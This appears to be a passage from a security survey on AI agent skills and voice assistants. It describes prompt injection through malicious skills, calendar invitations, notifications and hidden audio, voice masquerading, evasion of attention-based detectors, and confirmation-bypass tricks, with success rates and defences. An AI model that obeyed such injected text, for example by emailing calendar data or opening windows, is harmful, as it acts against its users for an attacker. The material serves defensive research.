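*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes treating every skill as untrusted until someone has verified it. While an unverified skill is loaded, the user would have to confirm every irreversible action. With a verified skill, the user would confirm only actions outside its approved list. This would give users a chance to stop a hostile skill before it does serious harm, but those who use many unverified skills would have to confirm actions often.

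*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has each skill declare the permissions it needs and checks every tool call against them. In tests on Skill-Inject, the benchmark of hostile instructions in skills, it reduced the attack success rate from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious injections and from 35.3% to 20.7% for context-dependent ones. It used about 25% more tokens and had little effect on ordinary tasks.

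About half of the previously successful attacks still worked. Broad permissions probably explain part of this, since a skill allowed to use the network can contact an attacker as well as a legitimate service. Pan and colleagues call for narrower permissions, with lists of allowed values for the riskiest ones.

Deriving the permissions from a skill's advertised purpose would have a similar weakness, because the attacker writes the description. A description such as "pays invoices and archives copies online" would justify the hostile step. The user's task is a safer basis because the skill's author doesn't control it.

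Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RuntimeTickets*, take this approach. Before the agent starts, the person or company running it specifies who should receive the result, what a valid result looks like and how much the agent may send. A language model reads the skill and proposes a set of rules for the task, which can only narrow those limits. A program without a language model then checks every attempt to send something. It allows a send only if

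r = s, v(x) = true, and N + n ≤ L

where r is the actual recipient and s the approved one, v checks whether the item x is valid, n is the amount in this send, N is the amount already sent and L is the limit. Hostile text in the skill may mislead the model that proposes the rules, but it can't widen the limits.

A skill might write a report and email it to a client. A malicious version also emails the user's passwords to the same client, whose account the attacker can read. A list of approved addresses would allow both emails. RuntimeTickets would block the one containing the passwords, either because they aren't a valid report or because the agent has already used its one permitted send.

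Gao and colleagues tested pairs of malicious and harmless skills taken mostly from *Skill-Inject* and *MalSkillBench*. They ran agents only on pairs where the attack involved sending something out and the agent had attempted it in an earlier test.

| Defence | Attack runs with a harmful send, main tests | Harmless runs blocked, main tests | Attack runs with a harmful send, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
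| None | 27.5% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| List of approved addresses | 15.8% | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| SkillGuard | – | – | 22.2% |
| RuntimeTickets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even without a defence, most attack runs did no harm because the agent never attempted the hostile step. The Claude Code results are all multiples of one-ninth, so they may come from very few runs. The agents still worked with RuntimeTickets, delivering the correct result in 68.4% of harmless runs, compared with 66.7% without any defence.

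The researchers had already specified the recipient, the valid format and the limit for each task, which made the test easier than ordinary use. The language model only had to link those rules to lines in the skill, so the results don't show that a model could work out suitable rules from a casual request such as "sort out my invoices".

The agent tests also covered only data leaving the machine, not attacks that delete files or change settings. A skill that slanted a report's conclusions could pass every check if the report had the right format and went to the right person.

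## Protecting spoken commands and user confirmations

Several of the defences described so far end by asking the user to approve an action. This works only if the question reaches the right person and the answer applies to the action that person had in mind. Speech makes both harder to ensure. A microphone picks up everything in earshot, including visitors, televisions and recordings. The user also can't see which program is talking, because the assistant and third-party skills use the same loudspeaker.

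### Skills that pretend to hand over or end

Voice squatting makes the assistant open the wrong skill. Zhang and colleagues also studied voice masquerading, in which a skill that is already open impersonates the assistant or another skill. The attack was possible because Alexa and Google Assistant passed most of what the user said to the open skill, including requests meant for the assistant.

Neither assistant could switch skills in the middle of a conversation, so if a user said "Open my bank" while using a quiz skill, the quiz skill received the request. A hostile quiz skill could reply as if the bank's skill had started and ask for account details. Google Assistant announced each new skill with a set phrase and a short sound, but when the researchers played a recording of that announcement from their own skill, study participants couldn't tell it from the real one.

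A skill can also pretend to close by saying "Goodbye", or by saying nothing, while it keeps the session open and continues to receive what people say. The researchers' test skill could stay open silently for just over three minutes on Alexa and more than six on Google Assistant, or indefinitely if people kept talking near the device.

Users had little chance of noticing that a skill was still running. In a survey of 156 owners of Echo and Google Home speakers, 78% relied mainly on a closing phrase or silence, not the device's light, to tell that a skill had stopped. To end a skill, 91% of the Alexa users said "stop", but Alexa passed that word to the skill and left it to close itself. Only "exit" made Alexa close the skill, and 14% of users said it.

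The researchers had placed harmless sleep-sound skills in the live Alexa store. In 9,582 requests, real users tried to open another skill 52 times and to stop or cancel the current one 485 times. Some swore at Alexa for failing to switch. An attacker could exploit both kinds of request, which together made up about 5.6% of the total.

Zhang and colleagues designed a detector for the assistant's maker to run. One part checks for silent replies from a skill and flags any reply whose similarity score against the assistant's own phrases exceeds 0.8. The margin was narrow, because legitimate replies in the researchers' sample scored up to 0.79 and reworded versions of the assistant's phrases scored at least 0.83. The other part infers whether the user is talking to the skill or to the assistant by comparing the user's words with known system commands, the skill's description and the skill's last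 reply.

This second part had a precision of 96.48% and a recall of 95.16% on 2,200 utterances, half of them attempts to leave the skill. The researchers had inserted many of those attempts to balance the test. In other conversations with real users, it flagged 341 requests, of which 326 (95.6%) were genuine attempts to leave, but nobody counted how many it missed. The complete detector caught all 25 masquerading attacks in a final test, though the researchers had written those attacks too.

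An assistant could remove much of the opportunity for attack by handling "stop" itself, as Alexa already did with "exit". Requests to switch skills are harder to handle because some are ambiguous. "Play thunderstorm sounds" could be a request to the sleep-sound skill that is already open, or it could name a different skill.

### Commands carried by sound

An attacker may not need a skill if the assistant obeys sounds that the user can't hear or doesn't notice. Zhang and colleagues list early attacks in which phone apps injected voice commands into the phone's own assistant. One team injected commands by causing electromagnetic interference in a headphone cable, and others disguised commands as noise or used ultrasound. The ultrasound attack worked only within 1.75 metres, so the attacker needed a device near the target. A smart speaker could also trigger itself by playing a recording that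 contained its wake word and a request.

Speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to an enrolled user, could stop many of these commands. It is weaker against a good imitation, so some systems add liveness detection to check that the sound comes from a person and not a loudspeaker. The survey *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) cites MagLive, which does this on smartphones using changes in magnetic patterns. It also cites attacks on speaker identification. Guests and children need to use a home's smart speaker too, so it might make sense to require a recognised voice for unlocking a door but not for setting a timer.

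Verification is less reliable when hostile speech overlaps with the user's own, because the recording still contains the user's voice. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes such attacks on agents that process audio. In one, the user asked for more air conditioning in the living room, and the agent switched off the burglar alarm.

### Hidden instructions in recordings

Older assistants turned speech into text before working out what the user wanted. Newer audio-language models process the sound directly, so a recording can influence them in ways that a transcript would not show. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, hid instructions in recordings that a user might give to an assistant, such as a meeting to transcribe or a song to identify. The attacker controls the recording but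 doesn't know what the user will ask. To prepare the recording, the attacker needs the internal parameters of the target model or a closely related one, and many developers publish these parameters.

The researchers tested 13 models, using 100 user requests they had not used to prepare each recording. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the attacker's goal. The goals included making the model refuse the user's request, give false information, show a malicious link or use a tool without permission. One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control, with success rates of 15% to 42%.

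Three of the models could use tools. In the most demanding test, the recording had to make the model read the user's calendar and then email the contents to the attacker. This worked 95% of the time on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini. The attack succeeded less often on Voxtral-Mini because the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, but no software outside the model required this confirmation.

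The researchers also tried the recordings on three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool use in 58%, 65% and 41% of attempts. The researchers had selected recordings that already worked on a local model, so a new recording would probably succeed less often.

The paper's claim that the changes to the audio are imperceptible is based on computed sound-quality scores, not a listening test with people. The researchers also didn't test phones or smart speakers. Their results show a risk to assistants that process recordings, but not that a hidden instruction would still work when played across a noisy living room.

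Most of the defences they tried did little:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Warn the model about injections and give examples | Attack success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most goals |
| Have the model check its answer against the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings |
| Hide parts of the audio and measure how much the output changes | Error rates of 21% to 36%, with the threshold set so that misses and false alarms were equally common |
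| Distort the audio and measure how much the output changes | Only slightly better than chance |
| Monitor the model's attention to the recording and to the user's request | Precision of 98% and recall of 93% |

Attention here means the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the output. The hidden instructions worked by drawing attention away from the user's request, which left a detectable pattern. When Chen and colleagues adapted the attack to weaken that pattern, the detector's recall fell to 69% and its precision to 90%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 points. This check requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model would depend on the developer to provide the check.

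### The Gemini calendar attack

Hidden audio takes expertise to produce. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, describe a much easier attack, for which the attacker needs only the victim's email address. They tested it on their own accounts against Google's Gemini assistants on the web and on phones, and against the version of Google Assistant that used Gemini. A typical attack had three steps:

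1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with hostile instructions in its title.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar tool returns the titles, which become part of the conversation.
3. The victim says something ordinary, such as "thanks". Gemini then follows the instructions, for example by opening the windows through Google Home.

The delay got around one of Google's protections, which stopped the calendar agent from starting the Google Home agent directly. Gemini's main model could start either agent, and by the user's next message the hostile title was in the main model's context. Speaker verification wouldn't have helped, because the person who said "thanks" was the real user.

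The paper covers 14 scenarios. Besides opening windows, the researchers had Gemini switch on a boiler and lights, delete calendar events, reveal the user's approximate location and start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. They also sent meeting titles and the subject of an email to an outside server. They relied on earlier research for disinformation, and presented phishing and a self-spreading email worm as extensions of the other attacks. The paper doesn't give success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, notes that asking about the calendar didn't always activate the hostile text.

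Nassi and colleagues rated each threat by combining its worst effect with its likelihood. They calculated likelihood as the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack:

L = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

For nearly all the scenarios, the likelihood score was (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, and the paper counts anything from 2.4 upwards as "very likely". It rates four threats as critical, two as very high and four as high. That is ten of 14, or 71%, although the paper says 73%.

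The researchers then estimated the risk with proposed safeguards in place, such as isolating the agents from one another and requiring confirmation for actions influenced by outside data. The likelihood fell to (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17, and no threat rated above medium. This result is fragile because the "unlikely" band ends at 1.2, so raising any one of the six scores by a point would return the six worst threats to high. The figures are also the researchers' own judgements, not a test of what Google did.

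The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google says that it reran the original attacks and many variations, and that its defences withstood them.

### A "yes" to a question the user never heard

Or Yair, one of the same researchers, later found a way around the new protections. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes hostile text that arrives in a message notification, for example from WhatsApp, Slack or SMS, and reaches Gemini when the user asks it to read their notifications. The old method of waiting for a word such as "thanks" now failed every time. Yair concluded that Google was checking whether the user's reply made sense as an answer to Gemini's last output.

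The new attack therefore had Gemini ask permission for the harmful action in a form that the user wouldn't hear or wouldn't understand, along with a harmless question that the user would hear and understand. When the user answered "yes" to the harmless question, the system treated that answer as permission for the harmful action.

Yair used this to open windows and start a Zoom video stream. He also had Gemini save a false fact in its long-term memory and schedule a daily task, neither of which the calendar attack had achieved. In a related attack, Gemini read out an invented message as if it came from one of the user's contacts. A confirmation step wouldn't have prevented this, because Gemini took no action beyond speaking.

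Google learned of the findings in August 2025 and confirmed in November that an improved classifier blocked the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports no evidence that anyone had used the attacks against real victims. The fix depends on recognising hostile text, so an attack that is different enough might get through.

These results come from 2025 versions of Google's assistants and can't be applied directly to Gemini for Home, Alexa+ or Siri AI. Amazon has tested Alexa+ by attacking it, according to The Register's *How Amazon red-teamed Alexa+ to keep your kids from ordering 50 pizzas* (2025). Anyone judging these newer assistants should also ask for independent test results, including results for attacks that begin with an invitation, a notification or a recording.

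### How often people approve without checking

An on-screen prompt avoids some of these problems because the user can read it before answering, but many users stop reading these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and the company has since published figures on it.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. The comparison is imperfect, since people may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

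A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, and once per session the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful.

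Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off Claude Code's permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Weak user review can lead to harm even without an attacker. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the confirmation prompt hadn't given enough information. For example, a prompt may show only the command that runs a script, so the user approves the script without seeing its contents.

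### Replacing routine prompts with an automatic check

In Claude Code's auto mode, the action classifier described earlier replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic ran it on the same dangerous commands that the testers had seen, and it blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%). The published figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
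| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to only 943. People might do better if they saw just the few commands that the classifier was unsure about, but the experiment didn't test that.

The comparison leaves out false alarms, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had at least one blocked action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the classifier was working without slowing people down.

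Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work or experience could explain part of the gap.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% across the full set, which included some that Anthropic never saw. But in September 2026, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode with a claimed 80% success rate. A platform should therefore keep its sandbox and permission limits even if it uses such a classifier.

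In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When a confirmation helps

A confirmation protects the user only if it comes from the platform, states the real action and appears rarely enough that people still pay attention to it.

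To meet the first condition, the platform has to write the question with ordinary software, not with the model or the extension. In SafeBreach's attack, a question the attacker put into Gemini's output counted as a request for permission. Ordinary software could instead read out a question that names the pending action, such as opening the bedroom window, and apply the user's "yes" only to that action. An extension might still imitate the question, as Zhang and colleagues' skill imitated Google's announcements, but the user's answer wouldn't authorise anything because no action would be pending.

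For the riskiest actions, a voice assistant could send the confirmation request to the user's phone and require them to unlock it. This would prevent a bystander or a recording from approving a payment with a spoken "yes". Users would lose the convenience of confirming by voice, and drivers would have to park first.

Displaying a command is not enough to tell the user what the agent will actually do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show a single line of raw command text. More informative designs explain the risk or ask the user to approve a whole plan. A plan is easier to understand, but approving it helps only if the software stops the agent from deviating from it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the approved action can differ from the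 one the agent carries out.

The same paper points out that users may need more information than the action itself to judge it. A confirmation prompt for sending the quarterly figures to an unfamiliar address looks much more suspicious if it shows that the address came from a stranger's calendar invitation. Systems that track where data came from, such as CaMeL, could supply that detail. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, also suggests showing whether the user could undo the action.

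To keep confirmations rare, designers have to choose which actions need one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its reviewer five questions a day with one that asks 500, and argues that people will read the five and click through most of the 500. An assistant could turn on a light without asking, then tell the user and offer to turn it off again. Nassi and colleagues recommend this approach, as well as a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Neither is enough for opening a window in an empty house, because a burglar could get in before the owner noticed, so the assistant should ask first.

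Users could also make some decisions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies whether people without a software background can set plain-language rules about spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. For example, an enforced rule against paying anyone new would block payment of a hostile invoice without asking the user to confirm, but the user would have to change the rule before the agent could pay a new plumber.
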